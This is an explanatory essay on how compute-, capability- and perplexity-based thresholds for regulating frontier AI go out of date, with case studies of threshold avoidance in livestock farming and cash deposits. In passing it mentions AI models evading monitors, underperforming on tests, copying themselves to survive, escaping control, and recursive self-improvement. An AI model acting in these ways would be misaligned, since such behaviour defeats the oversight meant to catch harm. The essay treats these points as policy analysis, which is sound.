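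Most leading developers no longer publish either number, so Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch AI puts at 10^26 could easily be at 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, so an outsider cannot tell whether it exceeds California's threshold.

### Two directions of ageing

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. Spending on chips has grown about threefold a year, and cheaper computation and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If this remaining growth continued for five years, the price of a cluster able to perform a 10^26 run would fall from $1 billion to about $120 million. Many more companies could then exceed the threshold with products nobody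 considers advanced.

Better algorithms work in the opposite direction. The compute that now achieves what the threshold amount achieved when legislators set it is:

E = T / g^t

- **T** is the threshold.
- **g** is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year.
- **t** is the number of years since legislators set the threshold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6. At that rate, E falls to 10^26 / 6, or 1.7 × 10^25, after one year. It halves every 4.6 months and reaches 10^25, the EU's threshold, after about 15 months. SB 53 became law in September 2025, so by December 2026 a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 operations would do what a run of 10^26 did when the law was signed. California's legislators took the 10^26 figure from SB 1047. Measured from June 2024, the equivalent in December 2026 is about 1.1 ×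 10^24.

Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on the rule's purpose. Legislators would have to divide it by six every year to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, but multiply it by 4.6 every year to keep covering only the few largest models. Starting from 10^26, the two approaches would give thresholds of 1.7 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26 after one year, a 28-fold difference, and after two years the difference would be about 760-fold. SB 53 has both aims, since it defines catastrophic risk by an absolute amount of harm but uses the compute test to single out "frontier" models.

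### How reliable the sixfold estimate is

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability depends on its training compute, F, in this way:

ability = k × ln(F) + b

The gain in ability from more compute is k, measured per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same methods throughout each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which raised ability as much as using about 6 times more compute would have (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

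| Llama generation used to find k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval | E halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 | 5.2 months |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 | 6 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 | 2.8 months |

Small differences in k have a large effect because k is in the exponent. At the bottom of the range, 1-fold, the threshold does not age, while at 50-fold E halves in about two months. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least, and could not explain its low k. The two older generations give a halving time of five to six months, so the commonly quoted "under five months" depends partly on the Llama 3.1 result.

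The estimate is also based on one company's models, with four sizes in each generation. It assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which the researchers lacked the data to test. If compute needs fall faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, the threshold ages faster than the table shows.

Two pieces of later evidence suggest that sixfold is now too low. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, better methods account for only about half of the yearly gain in ability, and more compute accounts for the rest. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If algorithms account for a larger share, g is larger too.

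The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research nonprofit that had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If the yearly rise in b also doubled, the sixfold factor would be squared, to about 36-fold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from better algorithms.

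### Anthropic's models below the line

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. The count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

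Kaplan expects the gap between compute and ability to widen, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). As AI makes research more productive, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

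Under SB 53, a single model above 10^26 makes its developer a frontier developer. Kaplan said only "most," so Anthropic could have one. Nesov guesses that its Fable and Mythos models used more than 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch calls the figure speculative and gives a range that starts at 5 × 10^25. Anthropic is therefore probably a frontier developer, and if so, its revenue makes it a large one.

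That status does not extend the law's main duties to the company's other models, because the framework, transparency reports and incident reports all concern frontier models. Suppose a developer trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another, nearly as capable and far more widely used, with 8 × 10^25. If each escaped control and injured someone, the developer would have to report only the escape of the model above the threshold.

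The law would not cover a developer that never trained a model above 10^26 operations, however large its sales. The New York and Illinois laws will have the same gap.

These figures don't show that any developer has kept a model small to avoid the law. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low totals to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has also argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

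Developers still have an incentive to stay below the threshold, and they would lose little by doing so. On Ho and colleagues' figures, training with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 lowers a model's ability by about 0.03 units on their scale. The leading models gain 0.55 units a year, so the developer would give up about three weeks of progress. Cutting a planned run from 2 × 10^26 to 10^26 would set the developer back about two and a half months.

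### What counts as training

SB 53 counts computing power used in later training as well as in the original run, which matters more as developers do more of their training after that run. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning totals 9 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. A second round of reinforcement learning of the same size would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

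The result is different if the developer makes several models from one base. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the base and 1.5 × 10^25 on each of three versions, for coding, chat and science. Each version totals 9.5 × 10^25, so none exceeds the threshold, although the developer has used 1.25 × 10^26 in all.

It is unclear whether some compute counts toward the threshold. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate the larger one's answers, which is called distillation. SB 53 covers the original training run and later modifications of a model, but mentions neither practice. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute used in the final training run explains too little of how such models became capable.

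The law also does not set the precision of an operation. Chips can calculate much faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the difference at 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin chips. The same chips running for the same number of days could therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of four. A counting rule for compute should set a standard precision and specify how to convert operations at other precisions.

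Counting the compute used in later training does not capture all the ability that training adds. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about the same compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25). On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, the first scored 130 and the second 140.5, according to 机器之心. The difference between the compute estimates is far smaller than their error, so a threshold could not reliably tell the two models apart.

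### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations has 33 entries from 12 developers, but it stops around the middle of 2025. Another 22 models might belong on it. Only two entries, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. No comparable count for late 2026 appears to be public.

Whether a model near a threshold is counted as reaching it depends on judgement. Inflection disclosed that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI still listed the model at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model trained with that amount.

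Two forecasts from 2025 predict rapid growth:

| Forecast | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Both forecasts cover only publicly known, notable models, so the real totals could be higher. They count a base model and its later versions as one model, or nearly so, whereas a law might count each version separately. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the number of models above any fixed threshold grows at an accelerating rate.

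Epoch AI's forecast also assumes that compute in the largest runs will keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that at least one leading developer has grown more slowly, so the near-term figures for 10^26 may be too high. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, so supply is not the obstacle.

For a regulator planning its staffing, these forecasts suggest that the passage of a few years changes the workload more than the choice between California's threshold of 10^26 and the EU's 10^25. Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, only roughly doubles the number of models above it by the end of 2028. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3 in the power law used earlier for accident losses.

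### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 the 10^25 figure appeared in a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

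The counts partly support him. Epoch AI's list includes companies much smaller than Google or OpenAI, such as Mistral and Inflection. It also includes GPT-4, which was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. In 2024, California's Assembly committee already thought GPT-4 was unlikely to cause a critical harm. But the burden on startups depends as much on the duties as on the threshold, and a revenue test like the one in SB 53 would exempt them from the heavier duties.

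Safety advocates, by contrast, criticised the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and that outside evaluators could certify themselves. The lower threshold would therefore have brought more models under a federal law that critics consider weak, while removing state laws that apply to fewer models.

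### Compute as a first filter

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that it helps decide which models to examine more closely. Compute is known early, a company can calculate it without legal advice, and large differences in compute do track differences in ability. The argument does not assume that a model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations is more dangerous than one at 9 × 10^25.

A filter of this kind should be set low, because missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one. If the duty above the line is to test a model and send in the results, covering a harmless model wastes some of the developer's time, but when a dangerous model falls below the line, the law doesn't require anyone to test it. The EU's rule partly follows this logic, since its line is lower than California's and individual models can be added or exempted. California's rule allows neither adjustment.

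Legislators could also choose a different scope trigger, and each has its own way of failing.

**Revenue.** A revenue threshold ages only as fast as prices rise, but it misses a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything.

New York's original threshold of $100 million in training cost would have aged faster than a compute threshold. The compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, and each operation also gets cheaper, so the cost could fall as much as ninefold a year. The threshold would also have missed capable models from the start, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said cost "a few $10M's" to train.

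A law could set a relative threshold, covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models a year to meet that test by 2030, with a range of 3 to 56, so the regulator's workload would stay manageable. But a developer would need to know its rivals' secret compute totals to learn whether the law applied to it. If the compute of the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year, a model that was once the largest would also fall below the threshold after about 18 months, though it would be just as dangerous as before.

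The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would vary a developer's duties with its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developer size is a steadier measure than the computing power used in one training run, but a small company with an efficient method could still build something dangerous.

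The total compute a company uses for research and training in a year, across all its models, would be a measure closer to Kaplan's point. A developer can shrink one training run by improving its methods, but shrinking its whole research programme without falling behind would be much harder. A regulator could check the figure against cloud providers' bills and chip purchases. The company would have to separate this compute from the compute that serves its customers, and a law would need to specify how.

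California could close part of its gap, without changing the threshold, by extending SB 53's duties to every general-purpose model from a company that has trained one above 10^26 operations. Anthropic's smaller models would then be covered if any of its models exceeded the threshold. To cover developers that have never exceeded it, the law would need a second test based on yearly compute or on what the model can do.

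## How capability thresholds go out of date

A law that tested what a model can do would cover an efficient model that stays under a compute threshold. Several developers already judge their models this way under their own policies. Better algorithms don't make a capability threshold obsolete, because it applies however the model gained the ability. Such a threshold goes out of date because of how the ability is measured and who controls the wording.

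### From a described ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the most useful example, because the company declared in November 2026 that it had met it. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, works like this:

1. The policy describes an ability, in this case fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's working definition is a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one.
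2. Staff gather evidence on whether a model has the ability. The policy names no test. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often, and began to require an argument that a model is far enough below the threshold.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board.
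4. Safeguards follow. For this threshold, Anthropic planned to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, to examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and to publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

The weakest link is between the ability a threshold describes and the evidence that a model has it. No test measures whether a model can help a company make two years of progress in one. A model could complete every programming task in a test without speeding up the company's research, because the company lacked the chips to run its experiments any faster.

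### Tests that become too easy

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 scored less than four points higher than GPT-4, although the models' abilities differ by much more than that.

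When a test becomes too easy for new models, it can no longer provide evidence that they are below a capability threshold. A model that can help a junior researcher and one that can replace a team may both score highly on it, so a high score leaves the question open. A low score on a hard test is a reason to think that a model lacks the ability, but it is imperfect evidence because a model can perform below its real ability in a test.

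According to a blog post by rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated by August 2026, and the company rated the risk from automated research "low" with less conviction than before. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that these abilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

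A developer without a working test has to use softer evidence, such as a survey asking its own staff how much the model helps them. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found the survey weak because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and people answer such questions unreliably. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

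### A baseline that moves

Many thresholds are based on how much a model helps people beyond what they could do without it, so whether a model crosses them depends on what else is available. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 25% can with a new model, an increase of 20 percentage points. If a rival has already released a model with which 22% succeed, the new one adds only 3 points. The danger from the new model is the same in both cases, and each developer in turn could report a small increase while the share of novices who succeed kept rising.

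SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information avoids this by ignoring what other foundation models provide. Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Now it can justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. To use this argument, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors, and if the argument plays a major part in the risk report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, so readers can in principle see both the absolute risk and the comparison.

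Thresholds for speed have the same problem. "Twice as fast" means nothing until the developer names the years it is comparing with, and the choice matters because progress was already speeding up before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

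### Thresholds that the developer rewrites

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research about once a year since creating it, and more often as its models got closer.

| Date | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split in two: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling" |
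| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| By August 2026 | Updated again, along with the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |

Anthropic presented the 2025 split as a clarification, and the last change appears in the contents of its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, observed in the critical review *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. The policy as a whole went through four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and then five between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

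The duty attached to a threshold can change even when its wording does not. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk. Otherwise, crossing the threshold leads to more monitoring, research and reporting, but does not by itself stop a release.

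### The November 2026 declaration

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. It thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

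METR had unusual access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The numbers behind METR's headline estimate of a doubled pace are:

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
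| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | A majority, perhaps 80% |

METR sees two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

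Whether these figures meet a twofold threshold depends on what the threshold counts and which baseline it uses. If only the part caused by AI counts, 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%, so the pace is about 1.7 times the old one and Anthropic is still below the threshold. If the whole speed-up counts and the comparison is with the years before April 2024, Epoch AI's near-doubling is included too, and the pace is about 3.6 times the old one, far above the threshold. The second figure is only a rough guide, because it combines a measurement of the whole field with one of a single company.

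On November 5, along with its assessment, METR published its judgement of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that calling the speed-up about twofold would have been more informative than calling it below two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold looked already crossed, though she did not present this as METR's official view (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people directing the work.

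Anthropic's position changed within days. On November 2, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold, though it had not found that any current model did. On November 9 it published the system card, or safety documentation, for Claude Mythos 5.2, which said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it declared the threshold met in a second amendment to the prospectus, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

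Zinner points out that the last two documents are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The result is still odd, because the company is over its threshold but its newest released model is not.

### Why "observed or expected" matters

Anthropic's threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it, and these can happen at very different times. Suppose AI help raises a developer's pace by 10% of its original rate each month, so that the pace doubles after 10 months.

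| How the developer applies the threshold | When it counts as met |
|---|---|
| Average pace over the past 12 months reaches 2 | Month 16 |
| Actual pace reaches 2 | Month 10 |
| Forecast for six months ahead reaches 2 | Month 4 |

The measured average lags the forecast by a year because it still includes months from before the speed-up. A company cannot observe its current pace, since it needs several new models to estimate a trend. Safeguards such as logging all development work take months to build. If they have to be ready when the pace doubles, a trigger based on the observed pace starts the work too late.

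The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check its forecast at the time. The length of the forecast matters as much as the number two, because a developer whose research is steadily speeding up can expect to meet almost any threshold eventually. A company could choose a short horizon to delay a declaration, or a long one to impress investors. Anthropic may have had the second motive. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, noted that the disclosure supported the company's case for its technical lead but also warned investors that safety limits might slow its products. Still, the declaration is more credible because it followed an outside estimate that pointed the same way.

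### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should base shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose a model predicts a four-token passage and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying these gives 1/64. Perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would have a perplexity of about 1.6. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.46 for the second. Lower is better for both measures.

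OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems.

Under the proposal, developers would adopt a series of limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. A limit might be a loss of 0.70, and its milestone might be that monitors catch 95 of 100 planted cases of misbehaviour. Once a developer reached that milestone, the next limit, perhaps 0.65, would apply. The limits would change as safeguards improved, not as prices changed or time passed.

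Loss is a better measure than compute because it falls when developers improve their training methods as well as when they buy more chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point, speaking personally, and Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Both comments appear in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Loss also varies continuously, so a model can't pass it like an exam.

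Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but raised three objections to using it as a limit. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out these objections.

The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how much this leaves out:

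| Model | Loss after pretraining | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The limit would also have gone out of date as a compute threshold does, because models with the same loss became much more capable. OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

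Kaplan also objected that developers can change the average loss per token by changing how they train or how they format the test. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is enough. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its average loss is 0.90 over 100 tokens but 1.00 over 90 longer ones, though it predicts the passage equally well. That 0.10 difference is nearly half the gap between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems. Each company also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels, and a limit that applied to all of them would require a shared test.

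His remaining objection is that, under a cap, developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He proposed tracking several things together, including overall ability, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover what the loss measure misses, but they bring back the problems of tests that saturate and baselines that move.

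Both proposals also need someone to choose the level. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can match 0.76 with open mathematical problems only because it has already trained the models. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess about what lies beyond it, so the scheme would have to rely mostly on the milestone for monitoring.

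### Who should revise the threshold

Developers argue that a threshold written when they knew less should not bind them. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and the history of one of its thresholds supports this argument. The first version of the policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted further tests. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that ability at that level did not justify the safeguards. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

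Outside critics have also asked for revisions. In its review of the February report, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked large speed-ups short of full automation. A company forbidden to change its threshold could not have corrected such a gap.

The competitive argument is harder to judge. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. This may be true, but any developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and it would justify loosening any threshold that a competitor ignores.

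Critics reply that a threshold means little if the company it restrains can write it, judge whether it has been met and change the consequences. Mowshowitz complained that the August report conceded versions of his objections at several points but did not change its conclusions. The timing also invites suspicion, because a company learns most about a threshold, and has the most to lose from it, when its models are close to reaching it. Readers of the changelog can see that the wording changed, but not whether a model would have met the old threshold.

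Anthropic did declare its threshold met in November after rewriting it, which counts against the strongest version of this criticism. But the events support a narrower version. In August the company privately thought it plausible that it was past a factor of two, but told the public that it was not. It declared the threshold met nearly three months later, after METR had published. By then the February rewrite had already removed the general promise to hold back models without the required safeguards, which weakened the threshold more than any change to its definition did.

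Anthropic has since asked for outside rules. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include testing, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Existing law does little to restrain companies from revising their own thresholds. Like OpenAI, Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so it can rewrite the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* without having to justify the changes under that law.

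## How organisations keep events below a threshold

A company that cannot change a threshold can still influence whether an event crosses it, either by causing less damage or by recording less damage than it caused. In both cases, the regulator receives fewer reports.

### What it is worth to stay below

Suppose a company must report any accident that does more than $150,000 of damage. A report costs it $20,000 in staff time, legal advice and inspectors' visits, whether the damage is $151,000 or $5 million. The company can cut a repair bill by patching equipment now and replacing it later, which costs an extra 50 cents for every dollar it takes off the bill. It gains by doing this when:

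k × (x − T) < C

- **x** is the damage and **T** is the threshold.
- **k** is the cost of lowering the damage figure by one dollar.
- **C** is the fixed cost of being over the threshold.

| Damage | Cost of getting down to $150,000 | Gain from avoiding the report |
|---|---|---|
| $155,000 | $2,500 | $17,500 |
| $170,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $185,000 | $17,500 | $2,500 |
| $200,000 | $25,000 | −$5,000 |

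The company gains at any figure below T + C/k, which is $190,000. If the method is illegal, it must also account for the chance of getting caught, p, and the penalty, F, so the condition becomes k × (x − T) + p × F < C. A 10% chance of a $100,000 fine lowers the limit to $170,000, and at a 20% chance of the same fine, nobody gains.

Estimates are the weak point, because writing down a lower number is easy. Engineers might honestly estimate the same damage at anywhere between $135,000 and $175,000. A company that chooses $145,000 saves the $20,000, and an inspector would struggle to prove that it had done anything wrong.

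Reporting an accident can also lose a company business. *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) cites a British review in which companies said they feared that reporting accidents would cause trouble with regulators or hurt their chances of winning contracts. But Etienne also notes that cost is only one of many reasons companies obey or break rules. The model explains why a company might keep an event below a threshold, but it cannot show that any particular company did so on purpose.

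From the most welcome to the most serious, the possible responses are:

1. **Real improvement.** The company prevents accidents or limits the damage they do.
2. **Staying small.** It keeps its operations below a size threshold, which is usually legal.
3. **Splitting.** It divides one event or transaction into several, each below the threshold.
4. **Low estimates.** It relies on an early or optimistic figure.
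5. **Relabelling.** It puts the event in a category that the rule leaves out.
6. **Concealment.** It knows that it has to report an event and does not.

### Hog farms that stay under 2,500 animals

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its Clean Water Act rules on manure for large livestock farms, which for hogs generally means at least 2,500 animals. The threshold did not change, so researchers could compare farm sizes before and after the duties became heavier. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) makes this comparison for farms that raise pigs to market weight, using the 2002 and 2007 agricultural censuses. In 2002 the number of farms varied smoothly with size around 2,500 animals. By 2007 there was a sharp break at the threshold, with unexpectedly many farms just below it.

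Researchers estimated that about 8% of the farms near the threshold that federal rules would otherwise have covered had stayed just below it to avoid them. The share was 10.5% among new farms, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), probably because a farmer who has not yet built a barn can easily choose a smaller one. It was around 20% in Ohio and Missouri and under 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin. Each state interprets and enforces the federal rules in its own way, so the researchers could not tell which rule the farmers were avoiding.

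A later study by Chen, Lade, Crespi and Keiser measured how this affected water quality, linking regulatory records of Iowa's livestock farms to downstream pollution monitors for 2000 to 2012. According to Ohio State University's summary, *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), ammonia concentrations downstream of the large farms fell by 6–8%, with the largest drops during heavy rain, which suggests that those farms were spilling less manure. But the rules also encouraged many small and mid-sized farms to enter the industry below the threshold. As their number grew, their pollution offset the gains, and the overall effect on water quality was not statistically different from zero.

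The rules led to improvement above the threshold and avoidance below it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Statistical noise could still hide a small net benefit, and the study covers only one state. Even so, the result suggests that judging a size threshold only by the companies it covers can be misleading, since a regulator who had measured ammonia only near the large farms would have concluded that the rules worked.

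Chen and Lade explain in *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations* that Iowa requires a manure management plan from farms with about 1,250 hogs or more. Their chart of Iowa farms still shows a spike just below the higher threshold of 2,500. A lower tier of duties therefore does not remove the incentive to stay below the higher tier if the step between them is large.

### Split cash deposits

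A bank has to file a currency transaction report with the Treasury if a customer deposits $29,700 in cash in one visit, because the deposit exceeds $10,000. The customer can avoid the report by depositing $9,900 on each of three days. This is called structuring, which FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* defines as breaking up transactions for the purpose of evading the reporting rules.

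The Treasury responded in 1987 by requiring banks to combine a customer's cash transactions in a single business day. The rule covers deposits split among three branches in one afternoon, but not deposits spread over several days. Congress had also made structuring a crime in the 1980s, after drug traffickers in Miami sent groups of people from bank to bank with small deposits, according to the Lincoln Daily News, a local news site. The offence carries up to five years in prison and forfeiture of the money. Between 2009 and 2014, the Justice Department prosecuted 787 cases against 1,126 defendants.

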